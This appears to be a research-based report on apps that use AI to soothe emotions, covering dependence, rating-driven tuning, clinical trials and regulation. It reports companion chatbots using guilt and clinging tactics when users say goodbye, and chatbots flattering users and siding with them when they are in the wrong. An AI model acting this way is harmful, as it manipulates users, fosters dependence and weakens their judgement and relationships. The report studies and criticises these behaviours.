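Across three sets of conversations with chatbots, the share in which users said goodbye ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%. It rose above half in some of the longest conversations, so the most involved users are also the most likely to say they are leaving.

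The team then tested popular apps, including Replika, Character.ai and Chai. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The companions answered 37% of the 1,200 farewells with one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), some hinted at something the user would miss, such as a new selfie, and some described physically holding the user back. The users were simulated and the conversations short, so the figure may differ for people who have talked to a companion for months.

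In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies increased people's activity in an app after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. People normally do very little after a goodbye, so even a large multiple can be a short time. They stayed because they were curious or angry, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. The same tactics made them more likely to feel manipulated and to want to stop using the app.

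These experiments measured how long people stayed, not whether they became dependent. But they give reviewers a strong reason not to treat time spent in an app as evidence that it helps, since annoyed users also stay longer. A picture app could use the same tactic by offering "one more, even gentler" version whenever Ruth tries to close it. The developer should make the app end the session at her first goodbye, which a reviewer can test in an afternoon.

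### What clinicians think

Clinicians see people whom short experiments miss, and many of them are worried. Their views are opinions and don't measure how common dependence is.

*Generative AI and Creative Mediums for Youth's Emotion Regulation* (Yoo, Munoz Lopez and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to covering picture apps. It reports interviews with 20 American psychotherapists, art therapists, psychologists and psychiatrists who work with children and adolescents. Each clinician tried a prototype that turned feelings into illustrated stories for about ten minutes, while imagining how one of their young clients would respond.

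Some feared that pictures and stories made for a particular child could lead to attachment or compulsive use. A psychiatrist mentioned "horror stories" about teenagers who had become attached to chatbots, though she seemed to be repeating what she had heard. Another clinician worried that a child could keep editing a picture until it showed a darker mood. Several thought the tool unsuitable for some young people, including those with depression who had no professional support.

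Clinicians also saw ways such a tool could build skills. A child could rehearse a coping strategy in a story before needing it, or bring a picture made at home to a therapy session. They complained that children get bored with the same worksheets, and liked that software can always make something new. That novelty could keep a child practising, or it could keep her coming back just for the pictures. The interviews cannot show which is more likely, because no child used the prototype.

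In a 2026 British Psychological Society poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists, 80% were concerned that clients were becoming overly reliant on AI, and 76% said that it was harming clients' wellbeing (Newton, 2026, *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%*). Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports on a larger US survey from April 2026. More than a third of the psychologists whose patients used AI for therapy or companionship said that these patients were dependent on it to some degree.

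Practitioners meet people who are struggling and rarely see those who used a chatbot for a week and felt better. Worried practitioners may also be more likely to answer a survey on the subject. For its survey, the American Psychological Association invited more than 22,000 psychologists and received 1,242 responses, a response rate below 6%.

### A test of coping without the tool

Developers can measure dependence by checking how well people cope without the app before they start using it, during the period when they use it, and after they stop. Momentary ratings can't detect dependence, because a dependent user may feel great relief every time they use the app.

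For a photo app, the test could work like this:

1. **Before first use,** each person chooses several personal photographs that upset them to about the same degree. They look at one, rate their distress from 0 to 10, spend ten minutes calming down in any way they like without the app, and rate it again. The fall in distress is their unaided recovery. They also say how confident they are that they can cope alone.
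2. **The developer then assigns people at random** to the full app or to a version in which they reinterpret the photograph aloud but see no new picture. A third group with no app would show whether the speaking exercise itself helps.
3. **After six weeks of use,** everyone repeats the unaided test with a different photograph, at least a day after last using the app. The order of the photographs should be random, because some will turn out to be harder than others.
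4. **Everyone then stops for four weeks** and takes the test again. The developer also records how many people refuse to stop, go back early or find a substitute.

Suppose that the average unaided recovery looks like this:

| Time of test | Full app | Speaking only |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| After six weeks of use | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Four weeks after stopping | 2.9 | 3.2 |

To find the effect of the pictures, subtract the change in the speaking group from the change in the app group:

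(2.4 − 3.0) − (3.2 − 3.0) = −0.8

During the period when people used the pictures, their unaided recovery was worse. Four weeks after they stopped, the same calculation gives −0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3, so most of the loss in unaided recovery had gone. If unaided recovery had improved more in the app group than in the comparison group, the pictures would have worked as training, and even daily use would be little cause for concern.

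Distress in the first few days after stopping is harder to interpret, because it could be a sign of dependence or of the original trouble returning once a useful treatment has ended. Comparing people's condition with how they were before they started helps to separate the two. If Ruth is no worse than she was before she used the app, it may only have been holding back a problem she already had.

If individual changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, the test needs about 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 points. Those most at risk should not have to go without help for the sake of a study, so the test should exclude anyone in crisis and allow everyone else to reach a person and return to the app. People who drop out at step 4 may be the most dependent, so leaving them out of the results could make the app look safer than it is.

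Even a good trial can miss rare cases. If serious dependence affected 0.15% of users, as OpenAI's figure might suggest, a trial with 200 app users would have only about a 26% chance of including anyone affected. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 2,000 users. Developers therefore have to keep monitoring for dependence after release. They can invite users to repeat the unaided test every few months, and look out for people who return to the same photograph many times a night, ask for ever stronger edits or keep overriding their own limits. A bad week can produce all of these patterns, so developers should ask the user about them rather than treat them as a diagnosis.

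### Withdrawing help gradually

Teachers and therapists often give a lot of help at first and then less as a person improves. Ruth's app could do the same. For the first two weeks, it would show a picture as soon as she had spoken. It would then wait a minute and ask how she felt before offering one. Later it would show a picture only if she still wanted one, and finally it would just remind her of the words that had helped before. Each step gives her a chance to find out that the dread can fade without the picture, a chance she would not get if the app always showed one.

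The schedule should be predictable. If the app sometimes produced a picture and sometimes didn't, for no clear reason, Ruth might try more often, as gamblers keep playing a machine that pays out now and then. She should also be able to pause the schedule after bad news. Some people will do better with permanent help, for example because of a lasting disability, so giving up the app should not be the goal for everyone.

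A trial of Therabot, a chatbot for mental health support, included a simple form of withdrawal. New Atlas reports that the app stopped sending prompts after four weeks, but people could use it for another four and continued to do so. This shows that they still wanted the chatbot, but not whether they needed it, because nobody tested how they coped without it.

### Usage limits and sudden removal

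One clinician in Yoo and colleagues' study suggested timers that shut the tool down, and OpenAI has added reminders to take a break during long sessions. Both are easy to build, but neither Yoo's interviews nor OpenAI's announcement shows that they reduce dependence.

A fixed daily time limit can cut someone off when she most needs support, or send her to a general chatbot with weaker safeguards. Time spent is also a poor measure of dependence. A person who opens an app for 20 seconds whenever she feels uneasy may be more dependent than one who spends an hour with it on Sundays, but only the second would reach a daily limit of 30 minutes.

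Limits are easier to defend if adult users choose them while calm, if they apply to new pictures and never to help from a person, and if the app lets users finish what they have started. For example, after three pictures in an evening, Ruth's app could keep the last one on screen and suggest that she call her sister. A firm limit makes more sense for a young child, who can't be expected to set one. However, clinicians told Yoo and colleagues that teenagers may avoid a tool their parents supervise.

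Removing a system suddenly can hurt the people who rely on it most. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which De Freitas and colleagues examined 54,861 posts on Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after an Italian regulator raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which many users found colder than the previous model. The team compared posts from the 30 days before and after each change.

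| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

After the updates, some Reddit users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. Their posts show real distress, but people who post about a chatbot on Reddit are often unusually keen on it, and software that finds words such as "depressed" can't diagnose the people who wrote them. Some of the anger may have come from customers who had lost a feature they had paid for. The reaction to Replika's update was stronger than the reaction to OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI had announced its update in advance and Replika hadn't, but Replika is also sold as a companion, so its users had more to lose.

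De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself and can make people more resilient, but that it leaves them vulnerable to whatever the company does next. If a developer discovers that an app fosters dependence, shutting it down at once could therefore harm the people the decision is meant to protect. Unless the system is causing immediate danger, it is better to stop accepting new users first, tell existing ones the closing date, reduce the help in steps, and let them keep their original photographs and their own words. If the danger is too serious to wait, the company should have people ready to answer users on the day it switches the system off.

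## Short-term relief and long-term wellbeing

People who can easily stop using an app may still be no better off for having used it. A momentary rating covers only the minutes around a session, while wellbeing depends mostly on the rest of the day, so a high rating can come before a lasting improvement, no change or a decline. Psychologists have some idea of when to expect each outcome, and experiments with chatbots show that people can prefer a system that does them no lasting good.

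### Why relief can leave the trouble in place

Suppose a dog once bit a man, and he now crosses the street whenever he sees one. He feels better each time, but he has no chance to learn that most dogs are harmless, so his fear persists. Therapists usually treat such a fear with exposure, in which the patient faces the feared thing in planned steps until it becomes less frightening. Exposure feels worse than avoidance at the time. An app that blurred every dog in his social media feed would probably get better ratings than a course of exposure but leave him just as afraid.

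Distraction can relieve distress without removing its cause. A woman who is behind on her rent can watch a comedy and forget about it for an hour, which does no harm if she deals with the rent in the morning. But if she opens a calming app every time she thinks of her landlord's letter, she may never answer it.

People tend to choose distraction when their feelings are intense and reappraisal when they are mild, according to an experiment by Sheppes and colleagues that Stanoi et al. (2024) describe. Users who open an app at their worst moments may therefore favour distraction, and software that learns from their choices will offer more of it.

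Researchers used to sort these strategies into good ones, such as reappraisal, and bad ones, such as avoidance. Many now think a strategy has to suit the situation, as *Moment-to-Moment Interplay Among Stress Appraisals and Emotion Regulation Flexibility in Daily Life* describes. This matters for image systems because most rely on reappraisal, the strategy with the best reputation.

### When reappraisal helps and when it may hurt

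Troy, Shallcross and Mauss (2013), in *A Person-by-Situation Approach to Emotion Regulation*, studied 170 people to test whether the benefit of reappraisal depends on how much control a person has over the source of stress. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Keeping Emotions in Check May Not Always Benefit Psychological Health*, the team recruited people who had recently been through a stressful event and surveyed them about their stress and symptoms of depression. About a week later, the participants watched a neutral film clip and three sad ones in a laboratory. The team asked them to think about some of what they saw "in a more positive light" and measured how well they could reduce their sadness.

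Among people whose stress was beyond their control, such as those with an ailing spouse, those who were better at reappraisal had fewer symptoms of depression. The reverse was true among people who could do something about their stress. Troy gave the example of someone in trouble at work for poor performance, who may make less effort to improve things if he persuades himself that they aren't so bad.

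The team measured how good people were at reappraisal but did not assign anyone to use it in their own lives, so some other difference between the participants may explain the pattern. The journal also published a *Corrigendum* to the article, which anyone relying on its exact figures should check. A later study by Koval and colleagues suggests a similar pattern. Using reappraisal in situations that people can control may go with lower wellbeing, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Individuals’ Well-Being Linked With When and How They Manage Emotions*.

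The kind of emotion may also matter. Shu et al. (2021) asked people to write about something that made them anxious or sad, and had strangers write back to help. The researchers expected practical help to work better for anxiety, because a person may still be able to prevent the threat, and a change of perspective to work better for sadness, because nobody can undo the loss. The results of their first experiment, which compared advice with emotional support, matched this expectation.

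Reappraisal suits Ruth's situation because she can't heal her brother. But suppose one of her colleagues uses the same app on a photograph of a written warning from his manager. He says aloud that the manager was having a bad day, and the app draws the manager smiling. He may feel as much relief as Ruth and give the same rating, while the problem at work gets worse. *Emotion Regulation in Everyday Life* describes a more serious case, in which a woman in a toxic relationship reinterprets her boyfriend's behaviour when she would do better to leave him.

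Before generating an image, an app could ask the user, "Is there something you could do about this?" If the user says yes, the app could help them choose a first step and offer the picture afterwards. Some users will misjudge what they can control. The question may also annoy someone who only wants to calm down, and asking it would probably lower the app's ratings.

### What a system learns from momentary ratings

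Companies train many chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People choose which of two replies they prefer. Engineers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies get higher predicted scores. A picture app could simply try edits of several different strengths and keep the strength that gets the best ratings.

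Either method favours anything that raises the score. Real relief raises it, but so can flattery, novelty or a user's wish to be polite. Suppose Ruth's developer tests two versions of the app. One shows a gentler picture. The other shows the same picture, then asks whether the user would like to call anyone. The first version averages 7.4 out of 10 and the second 6.9, because the question brings the worry back. Software tuned to the ratings will drop the question. The people who made a call may have slept better all week, but nobody recorded their sleep, so it can't influence the result.

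Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) name this problem in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They call alignment, the work of making an AI system behave as people want, myopic when developers attend to immediate preferences and neglect the consequences. They argue that the usual methods assume that what people prefer now reliably indicates what will benefit them later. Comfort and validation appear in the ratings straight away, but a gradual loss of patience with friends who disagree or take a day to reply does not.

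The article reviews other people's research and reports no experiment of its own, so it explains how harm could arise but not how often it does. It also accepts that the effects can be good, since an AI companion may reduce loneliness in people who already have a moderate number of social ties. It attributes the risk of harm to a person's circumstances and the company's business model as well as to training methods.

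### Flattering chatbots and the people who prefer them

Research on *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much, provides the clearest evidence that people's ratings can reward the wrong behavior. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common sycophancy is by giving 11 models requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or planned to do. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had been judged by other users to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

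The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either backed them or said they were at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Compared with people who got critical replies, those who got flattering ones changed as follows:

| Outcome | Imagined disputes | Own conflict, live chat |
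|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

People nevertheless rated the flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher for quality. Their stated likelihood of using the system again was 13% higher where the team reported a percentage. Some called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "honest". A company that tuned its chatbot on these ratings would make it more flattering.

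In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI system and others that it came from a person. Those told it came from an AI system trusted it less but were just as easily swayed by it.

The main weakness is that the experiment compared flattery with condemnation and had no chatbot that gave a balanced opinion. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the instructions for the live chat in an earlier version of the article. One chatbot had to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other had to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some participants may have been in the right in their own conflicts, in which case the critical chatbot pushed them towards apologies they did not owe. People can also be expected to prefer praise to blame. They might like tactful honesty as much as flattery, but the experiment didn't test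 that.

Pictures can also flatter users. If a user says she did nothing wrong in an argument with a friend, an app that illustrates whatever she says could show the friend apologising. She would probably rate the picture highly and take longer to ring her friend.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

Cheng and colleagues measured people's reactions on a single occasion. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for a month to learn what happens when a chatbot tries to befriend its users, for example by joking, expressing emotions, talking about its supposed life or showing that it cares.

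To control how friendly the chatbot was, they used a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that the software adds to the model's internal calculations:

steered state = normal state + λ × steering vector

The vector was trained on pairs of friendly and reserved replies. A positive λ makes the model friendlier, a negative one makes it more reserved, and zero has no effect. Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can override them in conversation. In simulations where users asked the chatbot to change its manner, steered models barely changed, while models with written instructions drifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

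In the main trial, 1,996 British adults talked to one of five versions, with λ between −1 and 1, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomly assigned half of them to talk about emotional topics, such as health or relationships, and half to debate government policy. On average, the friendly versions differed from the reserved ones as follows, with ratings on 100-point scales:

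| Measure | Friendly versions compared with reserved ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | 11 points higher |
| How engaging, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| How helpful, whole month | No significant difference |
| Mood just after a conversation | 2.53 points better |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.04 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.83 points higher |
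| Emotional health after four weeks | No difference (0.00 standard deviations) |
| Social health after four weeks | No significant difference (0.04 standard deviations) |

The friendly versions put people in a better mood, but the effect faded. Mood measured after each conversation fell by 0.12 points per session, or about 2.3 points by the twentieth. The study found no difference in emotional health, and the margin of error was only 0.05 standard deviations either way, so any effect of friendliness over the month was very small.

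People's attachment grew even as their enjoyment declined. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as liking the chatbot less over the month while growing sadder when each week's conversations ended. They estimate that for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a reserved one, one more person will show this pattern. The estimate is rough because it depends on trends in a few weekly answers, and the pattern is far from enough for a diagnosis.

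After a month, people who had talked to the chatbot about their feelings had slightly worse emotional health than people who had debated policy with it, by 0.06 standard deviations. This doesn't mean that the emotional conversations did harm, because that group was no worse off than people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once. The policy group was slightly better off than those people, so Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional group missed out on a benefit. But they did not assign people to the two studies at random, and the margin of error they give for the policy group's gain (0.08 to 0.25) does not fit their estimate of 0.09, so that part needs checking.

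The trial covered ordinary adults who used a text chatbot for a few minutes a day. It compared kinds of chatbot with each other, so it can't show whether using any of them for a month is better than using none. A 2026 study by Luettgau and colleagues, which Denton and colleagues cite, reached a similar conclusion about advice. People readily followed an AI's advice about their personal lives, but doing so did not improve their wellbeing.

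Kirk and colleagues also found that people liked moderately friendly versions (λ = 0.5) best. They scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale and found that the typical 2025 release scored about 0.28, with friendliness rising each year. This is consistent with companies tuning their models to people's first impressions, though fashion or deliberate choice could also explain it. The friendlier versions were also more sycophantic, so a developer who makes an app warmer to raise its ratings may also make it more flattering.

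### Evidence that benefits can last

Relief may not always be short-lived. Zhuo and colleagues enrolled 80 older people in Enshi, China, in a 12-week art therapy study and checked on them again three months after the programme ended. Groups of six to eight met once a week for 70 minutes. They described memories, moods, life events and hopes, which an image generator turned into pictures. In one exercise, people described their mood as a colour, a shape and a kind of weather, such as a grey fog with a little blue.

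The team measured anxiety and depression on scales from 0 to 21, where lower is better:

| Average score | Before | One week after the programme | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, art therapy | 9.67 | 6.81 | 7.12 |
| Anxiety, comparison group | 9.42 | 8.97 | 9.03 |
| Depression, art therapy | 9.08 | 6.42 | 6.78 |
| Depression, comparison group | 8.89 | 8.53 | 8.67 |

Most of the gain remained three months after the sessions ended, and the assessor did not know who had been in which group. A developer should hope for this kind of result.

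Several weaknesses make the study hard to rely on. The team assigned three neighbourhoods to the programme and three to the comparison group, so other differences between the neighbourhoods could have affected the scores, and the main analysis did not adjust for this. Thirteen of the 80 people had no scores at three months. Zhuo and colleagues call the comparison group "active" in one part of the article but concede in another that they had no active comparison. The second description is fairer, because both groups could go to the usual lectures, games and dances, and only the programme group also got a weekly session with a trained leader. The reported results are also inconsistent, since the programme group's average gain on the main test of thinking skills was 4.58 points, but the gains on its seven parts add up to only 3.58.

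Other research on AI art therapy often measures its appeal. Peng, Qian and Bao (2025), in *Fostering adolescent engagement in generative AI art therapy*, surveyed 444 Chinese school students about how enjoyable, useful and trustworthy they found such tools, and used the answers to predict their interest in taking part. The results help a developer attract users, but they don't show whether those users will feel better in three months.

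Therapy chatbots have stronger evidence because researchers have tested them in randomised trials. *The Digital Mirror* describes the best-known trial, in which Heinz and colleagues assigned 210 people with mental health problems such as depression and anxiety to either a month of treatment with Therabot or a waiting list. The Therabot group improved more and was still ahead at eight weeks. They kept access to Therabot throughout, so the trial doesn't show whether the benefit lasts after people stop using it. A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, since people on it get no attention and know they are missing out on treatment.

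The average benefit of chatbots in trials is modest. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarises an analysis of 18 trials with 3,477 people, in which chatbots reduced depression by about a quarter of a standard deviation and anxiety by about a fifth of one. Fifteen of the trials lasted between two and eight weeks with no follow-up, and only two had a follow-up at three months.

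Unlike a picture that only soothes someone, many of these chatbots teach skills that a person can use without the software, such as noticing a gloomy thought and testing it against the facts. That may be why some of the benefit lasts.

### How daily relief can add up to a loss

An invented example shows how every session can succeed while the person gets worse. Suppose a man uses a calming app three times a day, and each use raises his mood by 1 point for an hour. He gains 3 *point-hours* a day, where one point-hour is a mood 1 point higher for one hour. Suppose also that something about the app lowers his usual mood by 0.02 points a day, perhaps because he puts off dealing with his problems. He is awake for 16 hours, so on day *n* he loses 0.02 × *n* × 16 = 0.32*n* point-hours. The balance for that day is

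3 − 0.32*n*

and the running total since he started is

3*n* − 0.16*n*(*n* + 1)

| Day | Rise in mood at each session | Balance for the day | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +2.68 | +2.68 |
| 9 | +1 | +0.12 | +12.60 |
| 10 | +1 | −0.20 | +12.40 |
| 17 | +1 | −2.44 | +2.04 |
| 18 | +1 | −2.76 | −0.72 |
| 30 | +1 | −6.60 | −58.80 |

From day 10, each day is worse than it would have been without the app, and from day 18 he is worse off overall. The developer's figures still show a rise of 1 point at every session. The man is unlikely to notice a daily change of 0.02 points, and may well believe that the app is the only thing helping him cope.

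The decline is an assumption, and no study has shown that a picture app lowers anyone's usual mood. If his usual mood instead rose by 0.02 points a day, the app would be doing him a great deal of good, but the session scores would be the same. They compare his mood after each session with his mood just before it, and the slow change affects both.

A developer could get an early warning by also recording the mood people report when they open the app. In the example, that mood would be 0.6 points lower by day 30. But people's moods fall for many reasons, and someone who opens an app only on bad days will always report a low mood. The developer would need a comparison group to find the cause.

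### Can a developer tune for wellbeing instead?

The obvious remedy is to tune the software to something more important than the user's mood over the next minute. Companies that recommend videos and posts have already tried this. Denton and colleagues describe how these companies moved from counting clicks to estimating "long-term value", but usually measured it by whether people kept using the service. For an app that changes how people feel, that measure could be worse than momentary ratings, because people who can't cope without the app also keep using it.

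Asking users how they feel the next morning would be better than relying on quick ratings, but the software could learn much less from each answer. Sleep, work and family affect a person's mood the next day far more than one picture does, so the developer would need many more answers to tell a good edit from a bad one. Longer studies have the same problem, and their results usually arrive after the company has built the model. A practical compromise is to let software use quick ratings to adjust small things, such as colour, and to run a proper trial of anything that changes how people cope before releasing it.

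Someone also has to decide what counts as wellbeing. A developer who overrides what users want now for their later good is being paternalistic, and people differ about what a good life includes. One user may value calm above everything, while another would accept more distress to stay close to her family. Denton and colleagues want developers to state openly whose welfare they are trying to improve and over what period. Developers could go further by asking each user at the start what she hopes will be different in three months, then judging the app partly against her answer.

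### A trial that would detect the difference

To find out whether an app does lasting good, a developer needs to randomly assign people to use either the app or something equally engaging. Two chatbot trials are useful models. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments alone. This design separates the effect of the therapy from the effect of having any chatbot to talk to. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a trial in which 160 people used the chatbot Woebot, either with generative AI or with scripted replies. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had which version. But that trial lasted two weeks and had no follow-up, so it could not have detected a slow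 decline.

For Ruth's app, the unrelated pleasant picture suggested earlier would suit this purpose, as long as the people who see it also speak their reinterpretation aloud, so that they have similar reasons to expect the exercise to work. A third group could answer only the surveys.

Researchers should measure the main results outside the app. A separate survey could ask people how they feel at random times of day, without mentioning the app, so that most answers fall hours after a session. In the invented example, this survey would show an average loss of 0.41 points by day 30 (6.6 point-hours spread over 16 hours), even though every session still scored +1. The researchers should also use standard questionnaires for depression and anxiety, and ask participants about sleep, time with other people and whether they have done anything about the original problem.

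Everyone would use their version for at least eight weeks and then stop, and the researchers would follow them for another three months. The safeguards for the dependence test would apply here too. Compared with the group that saw the unrelated picture, the results might look like this:

| Ratings just after use | Wellbeing during the eight weeks | Wellbeing three months after stopping | Likely meaning |
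|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Higher | The benefit lasts |
| Higher | Higher | The same | The app helps only while people use it |
| Higher | The same | The same | People enjoy it, but it does little else |
| Higher | Lower | The same or lower | The app does harm that the ratings hide |

Such a trial has to be fairly large. If people's average moods have a standard deviation of 2 points, the trial would need about 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.41 points. Detecting a difference as small as the 0.06 standard deviations that Kirk and colleagues found between emotional and policy conversations would take more than 4,000 people in each group, or fewer if the researchers adjust for people's starting scores. Small developers could share the cost by testing several apps against one comparison group.

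The researchers should also ask people at the start how much control they have over what is upsetting them, and plan in advance to report results separately for those with more and less control. If the pattern Troy and colleagues found holds for generated pictures, the app could help people with a sick relative and harm people with a problem at work, and an average over both groups might show no effect.

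## Legal duties and the decision to start, continue or stop

The EU, the United States and China have no rules specifically for pictures that change how people feel. The closest rules concern manipulation, emotion recognition, medical claims and companion chatbots. An app's legal duties therefore depend mostly on what it senses, what its maker promises and whether it behaves like a person, and much less on what its pictures do to the user.

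### When the EU treats influence as manipulation

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, even a company based elsewhere, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has banned certain manipulative systems. For the ban to apply, all of these must be true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
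2. The techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by seriously weakening their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

A company can violate the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI without intending to manipulate anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of annual worldwide turnover, as eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports.

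Suppose a companion app makes a grieving man feel guilty whenever he tries to log off. The technique is manipulative, but if it only keeps him there ten minutes longer than he intended, the harm is not significant. If the same technique led him to spend his savings on the app, the ban could well apply.

Most comforting software is far below this threshold. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists systems that the European Commission considers unlikely to cause significant harm, including music recommenders that steer people away from depressing songs and AI companions that try to engage users without manipulating or deceiving them.

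The ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies only if a system leads someone to make a harmful decision. It would not apply if Ruth's app only left her sadder or changed her memory of the ward. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* describes a separate ban on systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Grief and sudden distress are not on that list, although a serious mental illness may count as a disability.

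### Software that reads emotions

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their face, voice or brain signals, but not their written words. Ruth's app is an emotion recognition system if it infers her mood from her tone of voice, but not if it only transcribes what she says.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned such systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly and does not accept general monitoring of stress at work. A call centre therefore may not analyse a worker's voice to decide when she needs relief, though it may soften an angry caller's voice. A school may not scan pupils' faces for sadness, but the ban does not cover software that infers sadness from what they type.

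Elsewhere, emotion recognition is legal, but the organisation using it must tell people that it is operating. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July, did not change the general starting date, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes.

The Act also classes emotion recognition systems as high-risk, so their makers will have to manage risks, check training data, keep technical records and logs, provide for human oversight, and test accuracy and security. The Omnibus postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to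 late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. A company that releases a high-risk system before the deadline can avoid most of these duties until it significantly changes the design.

The Omnibus also added a ban that affects photo apps. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer AI systems designed to make realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general editor if such pictures are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. Changing the brightness or background of an existing picture is allowed if the edit exposes no more of the body. Ruth's developer could therefore soften the light on a patient in a loose hospital gown, but needs filters that block requests to remove the gown.

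Another change helps with the image audit because developers may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct harmful bias even when their system is not high-risk. The processing must be strictly necessary, and developers must protect the data.

### When a wellbeing app becomes a medical device

In both the EU and the United States, whether a product is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. EU law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, monitor, treat or alleviate a disease, and excludes software intended for lifestyle and wellbeing. An AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk under the AI Act if it needs approval from an outside assessor, as many treatment apps do.

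The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draws a similar line. In the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), the agency says that it will not regulate low-risk products that only promote a healthy lifestyle. Software that plays music to "soothe and relax" someone and manage stress is its first example. The guidance would support different answers for different claims about Ruth's app:

| Claim | Likely status in the United States |
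|---|---|
| "Helps you relax after seeing an upsetting photo" | Wellness product |
| "Helps treat an anxiety disorder" | Medical device |
| "As part of a healthy lifestyle, may help you live well with anxiety" | Probably outside the wellness policy |

The wording in the last row resembles an example the FDA accepts for an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise. But the agency allows such claims only when experts generally agree that the healthy habit helps with the condition, and nobody has established that for edited photographs.

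A disclaimer won't protect a developer whose advertisements promise treatment. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that a product's design and distribution can also reveal its intended use. The FDA has not checked whether wellness products are safe or effective, so wellness status is not evidence of quality.

The FDA has authorised fewer than 20 digital devices for mental health, and as of November 2025 none of them used AI. In *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, written for an app company, Moen (2026) found no generative AI product for a mental health condition among the 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the agency's list in September 2026.

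In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper rates risk by how far the software directs or takes action and by what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. It does not specify which products count as devices. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper changes no policy. Comments closed in October, and Covington's lawyers think formal guidance could take years.

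### State laws on companions and AI therapy

California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that hold human-like conversations, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time. Operators must:

- tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human;
- have a procedure for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and publish the details;
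- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services.

People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one. The law probably doesn't cover Ruth's app, because the app doesn't hold conversations, but it probably would if the developer added a friendly voice that remembered her brother and asked about him every evening.

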